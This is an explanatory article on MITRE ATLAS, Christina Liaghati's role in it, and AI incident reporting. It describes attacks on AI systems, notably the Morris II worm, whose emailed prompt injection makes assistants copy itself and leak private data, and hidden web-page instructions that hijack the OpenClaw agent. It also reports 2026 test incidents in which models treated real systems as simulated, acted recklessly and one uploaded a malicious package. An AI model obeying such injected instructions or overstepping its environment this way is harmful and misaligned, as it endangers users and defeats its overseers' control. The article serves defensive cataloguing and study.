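# Christina Liaghati, MITRE ATLAS and the cataloguing of attacks on AI systems

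## Who Christina Liaghati is and where ATLAS came from

MITRE ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) is a free public catalogue of the ways attackers target AI-enabled systems. These are whole products or services with an AI model in them, including the software, data and people around the model. MITRE (2023), the US not-for-profit that runs the catalogue, describes it as a "living knowledge base". Its entries come from attacks on real systems and from realistic demonstrations by red teams, friendly groups that attack a system to find its weaknesses.

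Christina Liaghati, a physicist and systems engineer by training, was one of four MITRE contributors to the first version of ATLAS in 2020 and was leading the project by 2023. In February 2025, when she won a Federal 100 award for work on government technology, MITRE (2025) wrote that she "co-founded and leads" ATLAS. She has also done much of the work of explaining it to security conferences, podcast audiences and government agencies. Many other people built the catalogue with her, and they based its structure on ATT&CK, an older MITRE project.

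### MITRE and ATT&CK

MITRE, which has about 10,000 employees, runs several federally funded research and development centres. These institutes work for US government departments without being part of them. Liaghati said in a podcast interview from about the end of 2023, The Secure Developer's *The Need For Diverse Perspectives In AI Security With Dr. Christina Liaghati*, that MITRE advises its government sponsors, brings companies into the same conversations, and does not compete with industry in building tools. She called MITRE a "safe space in the middle of the community".

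That position matters for a catalogue of attacks because a company that has suffered one has good reasons to hide it, especially from competitors. In MITRE's 2020 launch interview, Charles Clancy, then head of MITRE Labs, argued that organisations will pool real incidents only if they trust a neutral party to gather them and keep some of the detail private. He cited as a precedent a programme in which MITRE helps airlines and others share aviation safety data.

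MITRE doesn't favor particular companies, but it does favor the United States over its rivals. It developed many of the ATLAS tools in direct support of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the Department of Defense and other agencies. In Eidson's *MITRE ATLAS Takes on AI System Theft*, an article MITRE published about the catalogue's new name, Clancy described AI security as part of a technology competition between states and said the country could not let others take the lead.

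ATT&CK, the model for ATLAS, is MITRE's catalogue of attackers' observed behaviour against ordinary computer systems. According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* page, MITRE began it in 2013 to record how skilled and persistent intruders behaved inside Windows networks. Adam Pennington, the project's leader, described its origin in Help Net Security's *MITRE ATT&CK project leader on why the framework remains vital*. At MITRE's site in Fort Meade, Maryland, one team was attacking a set of desktop computers while another defended them. Observers noticed that the attackers were not behaving like real intruders and asked them to change, but had no common language to explain what they wanted. So they went to records of real attacks, captured on decoy machines, and had both teams design their operations around those. The exercise produced a basic Excel spreadsheet.

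A shared vocabulary helps organisations learn from attacks on each other. Suppose a bank reports that intruders "grabbed logins from memory" and a hospital reports "credential dumping". If both use the same catalogue entry, a third organisation can see that both met the same method, check whether its own monitoring would notice it, and ask its red team to try it. Otherwise, somebody has to work out by hand that the reports match. Liaghati and Baker (2024) told an audience of security staff that US agencies such as the FBI use ATT&CK's terms in their public warnings about attackers. Companies were also using it widely by 2020. Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems* cited a survey by the University of California, Berkeley and the security company McAfee, in which more than 80% of companies used ATT&CK in their security work.

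*MITRE ATT&CK*, by Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, describes the catalogue's design partly to guide people who wanted to build similar catalogues for other technologies. Blake Strom, the first author, was later among Microsoft's contributors to the machine-learning version.

### Adversarial machine learning

Academic researchers had been working on the new catalogue's subject, adversarial machine learning, since at least 2004. Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on machine-learning systems and of defences against them. A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that somebody wrote, which gives attackers openings that ordinary software does not have.

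In evasion, the attacker alters the model's input but not the model itself. Clancy's example at the launch was a sticker on a stop sign that makes a self-driving car's vision system mistake the sign for a speed limit sign. In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the examples a model learns from. O'Reilly's *You created a machine learning application. Now make sure it's secure* cites the usual example, Microsoft's experimental chatbot Tay, which members of the public quickly taught to produce racist and antisemitic messages in 2016.

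Model theft means copying a model without permission. An attacker can send a paid service thousands of questions, record the answers and train a second model on them. The obvious motive is to avoid the cost of building the original, but Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) reported that theft was often a step towards evasion. A thief with a private copy can test disguised inputs on it without alerting anyone until one works, then use that input against the real system.

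These attacks don't fit neatly into the usual security routine, in which somebody finds a flaw in a particular version of a program and the maker issues a fix. *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix* (2020), the page on which the partners first published the catalogue, attributes such weaknesses to "inherent limitations underlying ML algorithms". The stop-sign sticker, for example, doesn't exploit a mistake in a line of code that someone could correct. But Microsoft had also found that attackers on machine-learning systems combined these methods with familiar ones, such as phishing and moving from machine to machine inside a network, so a list of machine-learning methods alone would have missed much of what the attackers did.

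### From the threat matrix to ATLAS

According to Liaghati, the project grew out of a conversation with one of MITRE's government sponsors, which led to work with Microsoft and then with about a dozen other organisations. They released the result, the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, on 22 October 2020. Eleven organisations had joined MITRE and Microsoft: Bosch, IBM, NVIDIA, Airbus, Deep Instinct, Two Six Labs, PricewaterhouseCoopers, the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, the universities of Toronto and Cardiff, and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.

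The partners wrote mainly for security analysts, who watch a company's systems for intruders, rather than for machine-learning researchers. Microsoft's reasoning was that "securing ML systems is an infosec [information security] problem". The partners therefore arranged the attacks in ATT&CK's format, which analysts already knew. Three years later, Liaghati said on The Secure Developer that the parallels with cybersecurity were "honestly why we made ATLAS look like ATT&CK".

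Some evidence of demand came from a Microsoft survey of 28 businesses, 25 of which (89 percent) said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Many of the security analysts thought of the danger as something for the future. The survey is decent evidence that some large organisations were unprepared, but poor evidence of how many. Eidson soon reported that 89 percent of organisations were not equipped, without giving the sample size. Even at the launch, Clancy thought that people often overstated the risks of AI. He repeated the power industry's standing joke that the electric grid's most dangerous adversary is the squirrel, and said that attackers on critical infrastructure did not usually turn to AI first.

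The partners promised to seed the matrix with methods that Microsoft and MITRE had checked against machine-learning systems in real use, but the first case studies were mixed. They included Tay, an evasion of the email-security company Proofpoint, a replication of OpenAI's language model GPT-2 and a misconfiguration at the facial-recognition company Clearview AI. Two more came from contributors' own work: a red-team exercise at Microsoft, and Bosch's experience with AI that runs on devices. MITRE's own contribution, on physical objects altered to fool a model, was still labelled "TBD". The partners described the whole as a "first-cut attempt".

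The new name came with the second version in spring 2021, though HiddenLayer, an AI security company, dates the release to June. Citadel AI, McAfee and Palo Alto Networks were among the organisations that had joined by then. They and the original partners added case studies, and the static table became an interactive website that linked each case to the methods involved. Liaghati, then operations manager of MITRE's AI and Autonomy Innovation Center, explained the name change to Eidson: "we knew it needed a stronger name to foster even more community adoption".

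Her reason was to get people to use the catalogue, not a change in what it covered. This was partly marketing, but the catalogue also depends on outsiders to send in cases, and they are unlikely to send them to a project they have not heard of.

### Liaghati's part in it

MITRE calls Liaghati a co-founder of ATLAS. Mikel Rodriguez, who directed the AI and Autonomy Innovation Center at the time and now leads security research at Google DeepMind, writes on his website that he "co-created" it. The two claims don't conflict, and the early lists of contributors show that ATLAS was joint work, though not who had which idea. In 2020 the partners credited 21 people from Microsoft and four from MITRE: Rodriguez, Liaghati, Keith Manville and Michael Krumdick. By the time MITRE's *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix* announced the new name, the MITRE list had also grown to 21.

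They do not show who kept it going either, though there is a little more evidence about that. Liaghati worked under Rodriguez in the early years. In a 2023 SC Media profile, she said she was drawn in by being able to "take someone's really cool vision and help them execute against that". She was speaking of her work in general, but the remark fits her job titles from those early years, which were about operations and carrying out strategy. It also fits the project, whose main difficulty after the first release was keeping a few dozen organisations contributing.

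Liaghati came to this work from physics and systems engineering, not computer science. She took bachelor's and master's degrees in physics at the University of Alabama in Huntsville, worked at the defence manufacturer Raytheon, and moved to MITRE in about 2016. Her doctorate from George Washington University is in systems engineering, the discipline of making many parts work together as one system. GW Engineering's *Alumna Christina Liaghati Named 2025 Fed100 Honoree* (2025) dates it to 2021. On the podcast she said that she tends to dive into whatever problem hurts people most, and that conversations with government sponsors had led her to see AI security as that problem.

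By 2024 she managed MITRE's Trustworthy & Secure AI Department, which had more than 50 scientists and engineers, according to *Christina Liaghati*, her speaker's page for a conference in Melbourne that year. Under her leadership, the ATLAS team also started a scheme for reporting AI incidents confidentially, and she took on related work for NATO.

Liaghati's leadership of ATLAS is well documented up to 2025, but it is unclear whether she still leads it at the end of 2026. MITRE described her as its leader in February 2025. On 9 September 2025 she spoke at the US standards agency NIST about recent attacks, and the notice for her talk, *MITRE ATLAS* (2025), gives her affiliation as MITRE but no title. The project still publishes new releases every month. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reported on the project's progress in May 2026,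 and Liaghati did not sign the post. She had signed *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024), which announced an earlier round of the same work in September 2024. Her absence from the later post is weak evidence that she has left the role, since the head of a project need not write its blog posts.

### Three ways in which AI meets security

In the slides for their 2024 talk, Liaghati and Baker distinguish three things people can mean by "AI and cybersecurity": securing AI-enabled systems, using AI to improve defence, and attackers' use of AI. MITRE has teams in all three areas, but ATLAS is mainly about securing AI-enabled systems.

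A criminal who has a language model write a convincing phishing email, for example, is using AI to attack. On the podcast, Liaghati expected such messages to become far more personal and to force changes in the filters that catch them. A company whose filter uses machine learning to spot the message is using AI for defence. If the criminal then studies that filter and finds wording that gets past it, he has attacked an AI-enabled system, and his method belongs in ATLAS. The Proofpoint case, one of the first in the catalogue, was an evasion of this kind.

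The division affects what one can expect ATLAS to contain. Rodriguez's more recent research draws on more than 12,000 real instances of AI use in cyberattacks, collected by Google's threat analysts. Most such cases would fall outside ATLAS, however serious, because an attacker's use of AI on an ordinary network reveals nothing about the weaknesses of AI-enabled systems. The two categories can overlap, since Liaghati and Baker's definition of attackers' use covers attacks on AI-enabled systems as well as traditional ones. An attacker who uses one model to write text that gets past another belongs in both categories, but only the second model and how the text got past it matter for ATLAS.

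## How an attack becomes an ATLAS entry

An ATLAS case study begins with an account of an attack, such as a security company's blog post, an academic paper, a prosecutor's press release or a submission through the website. MITRE's staff and their partners break the account into steps and match each step to one of the attack methods in the catalogue, which are called techniques. If no technique fits, they can write a new one.

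Every technique serves at least one tactic, which is the attacker's aim at that stage of the attack, such as getting into a system or stealing data. Many techniques have sub-techniques, which are narrower versions of the same method. ATLAS also lists mitigations, which are defensive measures, and links them to the techniques they hinder. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the July 2026 release of the data behind the website, contains 16 tactics, 101 techniques, 77 sub-techniques and 68 case studies. It also has 37 mitigations, if their numbering has no gaps.

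The technique Evade AI Model, which means getting a model to misjudge what it is shown, illustrates how the parts of ATLAS connect. MITRE links it to three tactics, because an attacker might fool a model to get into a system (Initial Access), to hide malicious software from an AI-based detector (Defense Evasion), or to cause harm through the mistake itself (Impact). One linked mitigation is for defenders to run evasion attacks on their own system and use the successful ones to improve it. Each case study that uses the technique records the tactic it served and the next step in the attack. A bank that checks customers' faces can therefore look up this technique to find past attacks and possible defences.

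Fourteen of the 16 tactics have counterparts in ATT&CK. The other two are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging. AI Model Access covers the ways an attacker can reach a model, from knowing its internal workings to standing in front of the camera that supplies its input. AI Attack Staging covers preparations aimed at the model, such as training a copy to practise on or crafting inputs that will fool it. MITRE notes that attackers can do some of this offline, which makes it difficult to prevent.

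### The tax fraud, step by step

Liaghati's favourite example is a fraud on a tax office in Shanghai. According to the MITRE case study, two people set up a shell company, got into the local government's tax system by impersonating other people, and sent invoices to supposed clients. They got past the system's face-recognition check with videos made from still photographs. They started in 2018 and collected $77 million. The security team at Ant Group, a Chinese payments company, reported the case to ATLAS.

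The case study has eight steps. The tactics below are MITRE's, and the last column shows which steps are ordinary fraud and which are part of the attack on the AI.

| Tactic | What the two people did | Part of the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Collected identity details and high-definition face photos from an online black market | Ordinary fraud |
| Resource Development | Registered accounts in the tax system under the victims' identities | Ordinary fraud |
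| Resource Development | Bought customised, cheap mobile phones | Equipment for fooling the check |
| Resource Development | Obtained modified Android software and a virtual camera app, which can supply a video in place of the live picture | Equipment for fooling the check |
| Resource Development | Obtained software that turns photos into videos, with effects such as blinking | Equipment for fooling the check |
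| AI Model Access | Presented the video to the face-recognition service | Attack on the AI |
| Initial Access | Passed the check as the victim | Attack on the AI |
| Impact | Sent the invoices | Ordinary fraud |

Only two of the eight steps involved the face-recognition model directly, and three more prepared for them. The other three were identity theft and false invoicing. Nobody trained a copy of the model or calculated how to mislead it, and the two attackers seem to have used tools that others had made.

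The matching also involves some judgement, and another analyst might have added a step to this case study. ATLAS has a technique for generating deepfakes, under the tactic AI Attack Staging, that would arguably cover making the videos. The case study does not include that tactic, and MITRE recorded only that the two had obtained the software.

In a 2023 fact sheet, MITRE used this case to show that attacks on AI were already happening, and described losses of over $77 million "through an adversarial attack on a facial recognition system". That attributes too much of the loss to the videos. They got the two people into the tax system, but the money came from the invoices, and the scheme also needed stolen identities and a shell company. The case is still good evidence that criminals have profited from fooling a model.

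### Feasible, demonstrated, realized

In September 2025 the ATLAS team added a maturity label to each technique to describe the evidence behind it. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research or an academic setting. "Demonstrated" means it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system. "Realized" means a real attacker has used it in an incident.

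In the 2026 data, tampering with the supply of AI hardware is labeled only "feasible". Altering a model's internal numbers to change its answers is labeled "demonstrated". Researchers at Mithril Security altered a public language model this way so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon, then uploaded it to a public repository. Evade AI Model is labeled "realized", and the tax fraud is one of the incidents that support that label.

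The labels help a security team tell a laboratory result from something criminals have done, but they record only the strongest evidence, not how common or recent an attack is. Training Data Poisoning, for example, is labelled "realized" partly because of the corruption of Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016.

A broad technique can also look better established than most of its sub-techniques. MITRE labels Manipulate AI Model as realized, but only one of its four sub-techniques, hiding malicious code in a model's file, is realized. The other three, which change the model's own workings or the instructions packaged with it, are merely demonstrated. A reader who looked only at the broad technique might conclude that attackers are known to have altered what models do, when the evidence is mostly about malware hidden in model files.

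### A real campaign and a researchers' worm

Two cases in the slides that Liaghati and her colleague Baker presented in 2024 show the difference between an incident and a demonstration. In the ShadowRay incident, attackers took over computers that companies were using to run AI. Morris II was a demonstration in which researchers built a prompt that could spread itself between AI email assistants.

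ShadowRay takes its name from Ray, an open-source tool for spreading AI work across many machines. Ray accepts jobs without a password from anyone who can reach it over a network, and its default settings can leave it open to the internet. Researchers at the security company Oligo found that attackers had been exploiting this for at least seven months. On the victims' machines, the researchers found programs mining cryptocurrency and signs that intruders could run commands remotely. They valued the compromised machines at nearly $1 billion, a figure that doesn't measure the victims' losses.

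Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, fixed four of the five flaws researchers had reported. It disputes that the missing password check is a flaw, because it intends people to run Ray inside a protected network. According to the MITRE case study, automatic scans don't report the problem while it is listed as disputed.

The ShadowRay attackers didn't have to fool a model at any step, but the campaign belongs in ATLAS because the catalogue covers whole AI-enabled systems, including the machines they run on. MITRE included both actions that Oligo observed and actions that attackers could have taken. For example, one step describes how stolen passwords for Hugging Face, a public model repository, "could allow" an attacker to replace a victim's models with malicious ones. The case study gives no evidence that anyone did so.

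Researchers Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi created Morris II. They sent an email containing a prompt injection, text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. The target was an assistant that stores incoming mail and consults it when drafting replies. The hidden instructions made the assistant copy them into its reply and include private information. If the recipient had a similar assistant, the text could spread again without anyone clicking anything.

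MITRE classifies ShadowRay as an incident and Morris II as an exercise. ShadowRay was evidence that attackers were already at work, so a company running Ray in 2024 had reason to check its machines that day. Morris II was more relevant to design, since it showed what could go wrong if companies let assistants read strangers' messages and send replies containing private data.

### OpenClaw and faster cataloguing

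ATLAS used to add attacks slowly. Researchers presented Morris II in March 2024, but the catalogue's entry for it dates from March 2025. MITRE's release notes list only three updates in 2024. By May 2026, Cunningham and Dotter reported, the team had moved to monthly releases and published its first rapid-response report, on an AI assistant called OpenClaw.

OpenClaw, formerly ClawdBot, is an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers and connect to their messaging accounts. It is an AI agent, meaning that it can take actions such as running commands as well as answer questions. MITRE (2026) investigated four attacks on it, dated between 25 January and 3 February 2026:

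- A researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels exposed on the internet, read the passwords and keys stored in some of them, and got the assistant to run commands.
- The same researcher published an add-on with hidden instructions, which made the assistant contact his server. He used the access only to warn people.
- Researchers at the company DepthFirst showed that one click on a malicious link could give an attacker control of the user's computer.
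- Researchers at HiddenLayer showed that instructions hidden in a web page could put the assistant under an attacker's lasting remote control.

The catalogue's entries for all four attacks are dated 6 February, three days after the last attack, and MITRE published its report on 9 February. The team counted seven new techniques. Its main finding was that the most dangerous attacks on such assistants may come from "high-level abuses of trust, configuration, and autonomy", not only from programming errors. An assistant that reads web pages, remembers what it has read and runs commands can be dangerous even when each function works as intended, because an attacker can write the pages it reads.

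The cases broadly support this, although the one-click attack also relied on a conventional software vulnerability. The team's claim that OpenClaw opened "entirely new" routes of attack is harder to accept for the exposed control panels. The attackers in ShadowRay had also found systems that their owners had left open to the internet, a mistake much older than AI.

Some signs of haste remain. The MITRE report lists the defences for three techniques, including the one for changing an agent's configuration, as "Still Under Investigation". It also puts downloads of the malicious add-on at more than 4,000 in an hour, whereas the MITRE case study records 16 users who downloaded and ran it in its first eight hours. The larger number may well come from an inflated counter, since the report mentions it while explaining how an attacker could create false trust in an add-on. The 16 users are the better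 measure of the demonstration's reach.

All four attacks came from researchers, and the catalogue correctly classifies each as an exercise. MITRE's publicity was less precise. The report describes "critical incidents", and Sundar (2026) announced in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* that the team had deduced "chokepoint techniques that adversaries rely on". None of the four cases involved a hostile attacker, so the team could not have learned from them what adversaries rely on.

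In this field, "real-world" often describes only the target, not the attacker. OpenClaw was real software, its exposed control panels belonged to real people, and 16 users ran a stranger's add-on. The demonstrations are therefore better evidence than a laboratory experiment on a model. They show that the attacks would have worked, but not that criminals were using them or how likely they were to start. The MITRE report nevertheless treats maturity "as a proxy for real-world likelihood", which is more than the labels can support. A curious and skilled researcher can demonstrate an attack that criminals may ignore because they have easier ways to make money.

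### What a count of entries can show

Of the 68 case studies in the July 2026 data, 50 are exercises and 18 are incidents. The incidents vary in who attacked and whether the attack worked. The attackers in the Clearview AI case were outside researchers who got into a private code repository because a wrong setting let anyone register an account. In another incident, somebody slipped destructive instructions into Amazon's AI coding assistant, but a syntax error stopped them from running. In a third, malware contained a prompt injection meant to fool AI-based malware detectors, but it failed on the models Check Point's researchers tried.

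MITRE has also included some cases that don't involve an attack on an AI-enabled system. One concerns LAMEHUG, malware that Ukrainian authorities attributed to a Russian state-backed group. The malware used a language model to generate commands to run on infected computers, but its target was Ukraine's security and defence sector. The catalogue's stated purpose seems to exclude such uses of AI by attackers.

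The mix of incidents and exercises affects anyone who uses ATLAS as a dataset. A December 2025 study of threats to machine learning draws on 26 ATLAS incidents, but the catalogue contained only 14 at the end of that year by MITRE's present labels. If the 26 are all separate case studies, at least 12 of them must be exercises. The sample is reasonable for studying how attacks work, but a ranking of the most common methods would partly reflect which ones researchers prefer to try.

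The catalogue's growth does not show that attacks are increasing either. In September 2025 it had 66 techniques and 33 case studies. By July 2026 it had 101 techniques and more than twice as many case studies. At least 23 of the 35 new cases describe events from before September 2025, so most of the increase in case studies came from adding older events. MITRE also had more help. Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 organisations, including five banks and several security companies, for their part in a project that produced more than 20 case studies.

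Entries can also represent very different amounts of activity. Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of copying its Claude models' abilities with about 24,000 accounts and 16 million queries. ATLAS records this as one case study, while it records the four OpenClaw demonstrations, all within ten days, as four separate ones. A chart of entries by target would make OpenClaw look like the bigger problem.

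Security vendors reported at least eight of the 18 incidents. They benefit from publishing, since a frightening discovery advertises their products, and they look hardest for the kinds of attack they sell protection against. Zenity, a company that specialises in securing AI agents, helped MITRE develop a set of agent techniques in 2025, and two of Zenity's demonstrations are case studies. There is nothing improper in this, and vendors often see attacks that nobody else does. But an attack that no vendor is looking for, on a company that prefers to keep quiet, is unlikely to reach a public catalogue. MITRE's scheme for confidential reports is meant to capture some of those cases.

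ATLAS cannot be used to estimate the rate of attacks on AI systems because it lacks both the number of systems at risk and the total number of attacks, including those that failed or went unnoticed. It is better suited to showing an organization whether anyone has carried out a particular attack on a system like its own, and how. One well-documented case is enough for that, even if the rest of the collection is unrepresentative.

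The labels and sources partly answer these objections by letting readers set aside the exercises, look for realized techniques, see who reported each incident and, in most cases, follow a link to the original account. Five of the 68 case studies cite no source. Four are exercises that Microsoft, MITRE and the identity-checking company iProov ran themselves. The fifth is an incident in which somebody flooded a virus-sharing service with altered ransomware samples, and readers have only the account that McAfee's researchers gave to ATLAS.

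## How MITRE collects and shares reports of AI incidents

Liaghati said MITRE started its AI Incident Sharing initiative because organisations know very little about attacks on AI systems other than their own. If someone tricks a bank's customer-service chatbot into revealing account details, for example, the bank can't tell whether this is a rare event or happens to other banks every week, so it can't judge how much to spend on preventing it. In IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident-sharing initiative*, she said the goal was to get data "outside of an organization's single view", so that others could decide which risks to deal with first. About a year earlier, on The Secure Developer, she had argued that organisations using AI share suppliers and a reputation, and would waste effort by tackling the same problems separately.

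ATLAS solves only part of this problem, because a public case study usually depends on somebody wanting to publish it. MITRE opened a website for confidential incident reports in September 2024 and announced it on 2 October. According to MITRE (2024), the scheme built on two years of sharing incidents within the ATLAS community.

### What happens to a report

Anyone can report an AI incident through the public website, and few fields on the form are required. Colter and colleagues, who included Liaghati, thought defenders could learn most from details of the AI components, the affected system and its users, the attacker, and how staff detected the incident. They based the report's structure on STIX, a standard format for exchanging threat information between computers, so it would fit with existing security practice.

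The bank hands over the report under a data-sharing agreement, and MITRE keeps it in a protected database. MITRE can then remove the identifying details and share the rest with a group of trusted organisations. It also planned to combine reports into dashboards showing trends. The slides Liaghati and Baker presented in December 2024 still labelled the dashboard "notional".

Liaghati told IT Brew that MITRE kept the required fields to a minimum to make sharing easier. The people who know most about an incident are usually busy cleaning it up, and they may need a lawyer's approval for every extra fact. But a short report can leave out what its readers need. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) surveyed 12 reporting systems and found that inconsistent questions often missed details needed to decide how urgent a problem was. Their system,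 FLARE-AI, has six required fields and up to 30 optional ones, and shows people only the questions relevant to their case.

According to IT Brew, an organisation that submits a report becomes a member of the group that receives the data, but MITRE's announcement promises only to consider it for membership. Restricting the data to members gives companies a reason to contribute, because if anyone could read the reports, each company would do best by reading the others' and sending none. Members who have their own secrets in the database also have a reason to protect everyone else's.

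The drawback is that a company with no incident to report, or one that failed to notice its incident, may not receive the warnings. In their slides, Liaghati and Baker also invited organisations to submit successful red-team exercises, which could be a way round this. That makes it easier to contribute, but the database could then mix real attacks with demonstrations, as ATLAS does.

### Incidents, vulnerabilities and accidents

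An incident report describes something that happened, while a vulnerability report describes a flaw that somebody could exploit. In the ShadowRay case, the missing password check in Ray was the (disputed) vulnerability, and the takeover of companies' machines was the incident.

MITRE has a separate project for vulnerabilities, the AI Risk Database. Liaghati and Baker said it was inspired by VirusTotal, a service that checks suspicious files with many antivirus programs. They planned for people to test models with Dioptra, a free testing platform from NIST, and submit the results to the database, where other users could verify them. In *Secure AI with Threat-Informed Defense*, Sundar (2025) listed reproducible vulnerability reports as a goal for that year, separate from incident sharing.

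It makes sense to keep vulnerability reports separate from incident reports because they need different amounts of secrecy. A vulnerability report on a public model can be open and checkable, since anyone with a copy of the model can repeat the test, but outsiders can't repeat an incident involving a bank's customer data.

The incident scheme accepts reports of accidents as well as attacks. If the chatbot had revealed the account details through its own error, the bank could still report it. The scheme is broader than ATLAS and closer to what Liaghati calls AI assurance, which covers safety and reliability as well as security. NIST, by contrast, planned one stream of guidance for attacks on AI and another for misuse and malfunction in *AI Incident Management*, its slides for a May 2026 workshop. A single place to send reports helps because staff may not know at first whether they are dealing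 with an attack or a fault.

### When a model under test is the intruder

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI ran a security evaluation with safeguards too weak to stop its models from compromising another AI company's systems. According to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), other developers quickly found similar incidents that they had not previously discovered or disclosed. Anthropic disclosed four, and explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that testers had told its models they were in a simulation, although a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

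Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, blames the failures on faulty test environments and argues that years-old cybersecurity standards would have prevented them. Anthropic acknowledged the misconfiguration but also judged its models' behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Both explanations can be true, and a useful incident report would need to cover both the test environment and the model.

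Going by the wording of the announcement, these cases seem to meet MITRE's definition of an incident, since they were accidents involving AI-enabled systems. MITRE has not announced a decision on them. They fit less easily into ATLAS, where the attacker is normally human and the AI-enabled system is the target. Here the AI was the intruder, and no human wanted it to break into a real company. An analyst could probably match the malicious package to a technique, but would then have to treat a developer testing its own product as the adversary.

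US agencies now have a separate name for such events. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. ("Super intelligence" is the current administration's term for AI in general.) "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. The definition therefore covers an agent that leaves a badly built test on its own but not one that follows an attacker's prompt injection, though MITRE's scheme could take reports of both.

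### Results so far

MITRE has not published how many reports it has received, how many organisations receive them, or any trends in the data. The scheme still appears to be open. The *2025 Impact Report* of the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, the MITRE centre that launched the scheme, invites organisations to take part. Published in 2026, it gives totals for the centre's researchers and research projects but not for incident reports.

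Incident sharing also seems to have become a lower priority. Sundar included faster sharing among four AI security goals for 2025, but *A Threat-Informed Community is Necessary for Defense to Function* (Sundar, 2026) does not list it among the goals for 2026. Cunningham and Dotter reviewed the project's progress in May 2026 and counted new techniques, mitigations and case studies, but reported no results from incident sharing. This doesn't prove that the scheme has failed, because it is confidential and its members could be exchanging useful reports without telling anyone else.

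A rival proposal is stronger evidence that few organisations use MITRE's 2024 scheme. In August 2026, a coalition of technology companies proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a confidential system for reporting AI security incidents and near misses. The Linux Foundation's announcement, *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), says there is no "broadly adopted community framework" for sharing such failures confidentially. The coalition had a reason to play down existing schemes. But the drafters included contributors from CrowdStrike, which had worked with MITRE on the project that produced the 2024 scheme, so at least some of them were well placed to know about it.

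Public trackers have collected many more reports. According to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*, the AI Incident Database had compiled reports on 1,140 incidents by 2025, and a mostly automated tracker at the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, was adding about 330 reports a month. But these trackers can't replace what MITRE set out to build, because the AI Incident Database covers publicly disclosed incidents and MITRE wanted the ones companies don't disclose.

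### Can confidential reports show which risks are common?

Even a voluntary scheme that receives many reports might not answer Liaghati's original question. Companies choose whether to report, and those with good monitoring and less cautious lawyers will probably report more. For example, twenty reports of leaking chatbots and two of poisoned training data could mean that leaks are ten times as common, or just that they are easier to notice and less embarrassing to admit. Sean McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database, makes a related point in the workshop programme, NIST (2026): incidents in isolation offer little insight into how likely they are to recur. As with ATLAS, MITRE would also need to know how many systems were at risk.

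Removing names while keeping a report useful is also difficult. In *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026), Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute describes AI failures as closely tied to a system's data, model components and setting. Those are the details most likely to identify the victim. A report that says only "A financial company's chatbot revealed customer data" protects the bank's identity but gives other banks little to act on. If MITRE adds the model, the tools the chatbot could use and the wording of the attack, the report becomes useful, but competitors may guess which bank it describes.

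Outsiders also can't check the data in MITRE's protected database. ATLAS case studies usually link to the original account, but anyone reading about a trend drawn from the database would have to trust both MITRE and the companies that reported the incidents. Turri would prefer first-hand, validated reports that somebody can investigate.

Still, many companies would probably share nothing otherwise. Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, argues in its *SAFE Explained* that disclosure rules encourage companies to reveal the minimum, whereas a scheme meant for learning lets engineers speak instead of lawyers. Mitiga has an interest in the subject because it sells tools for investigating incidents, but the argument is plausible, since a company writing for regulators and investors has good reason to be brief.

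The best evidence that confidential reporting can work comes from aviation. Mitiga counts about two million reports from pilots and air traffic controllers to a voluntary NASA scheme since the 1970s. MITRE's own model is a different programme, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing. In *Pioneering Partnership Celebrates 15 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*, McCollum credits that programme with much of the improvement in US air safety, though McCollum was writing for MITRE, which helped to build it. The comparison is encouraging but makes the prospects for AI look better than they are. Aviation authorities investigate crashes even if an airline doesn't volunteer the facts, and they know how many flights take off, whereas nobody has a comparable count of AI-enabled systems.

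### Compulsory reporting

A legal duty to report would give companies less choice about what to reveal, at least for the incidents it covered. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, McGregor argues that such a duty would serve companies' own interests, because without good government statistics the public will blame the most responsible company for harm done by the least responsible. But the duty works only if companies know what counts as an incident and somebody enforces it. The Future Society's (2026) report on the 2025 Athens Roundtable, a meeting about serious AI incidents, found that definitions were inconsistent and enforcement was largely absent.

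The US bill that Liaghati welcomed in 2024, the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, would not have gone that far. It would have required NIST to add AI vulnerabilities to its national database and to examine the need for voluntary incident reporting. A House committee had approved it shortly before MITRE's launch, and Liaghati told IT Brew that MITRE was "excited" about the extra data on vulnerabilities. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. In November 2026 Thallam was still discussing a federal incident-reporting system as something Congress could create. Liaghati's support for the bill is therefore weak evidence of whether she would favour compulsory reports.

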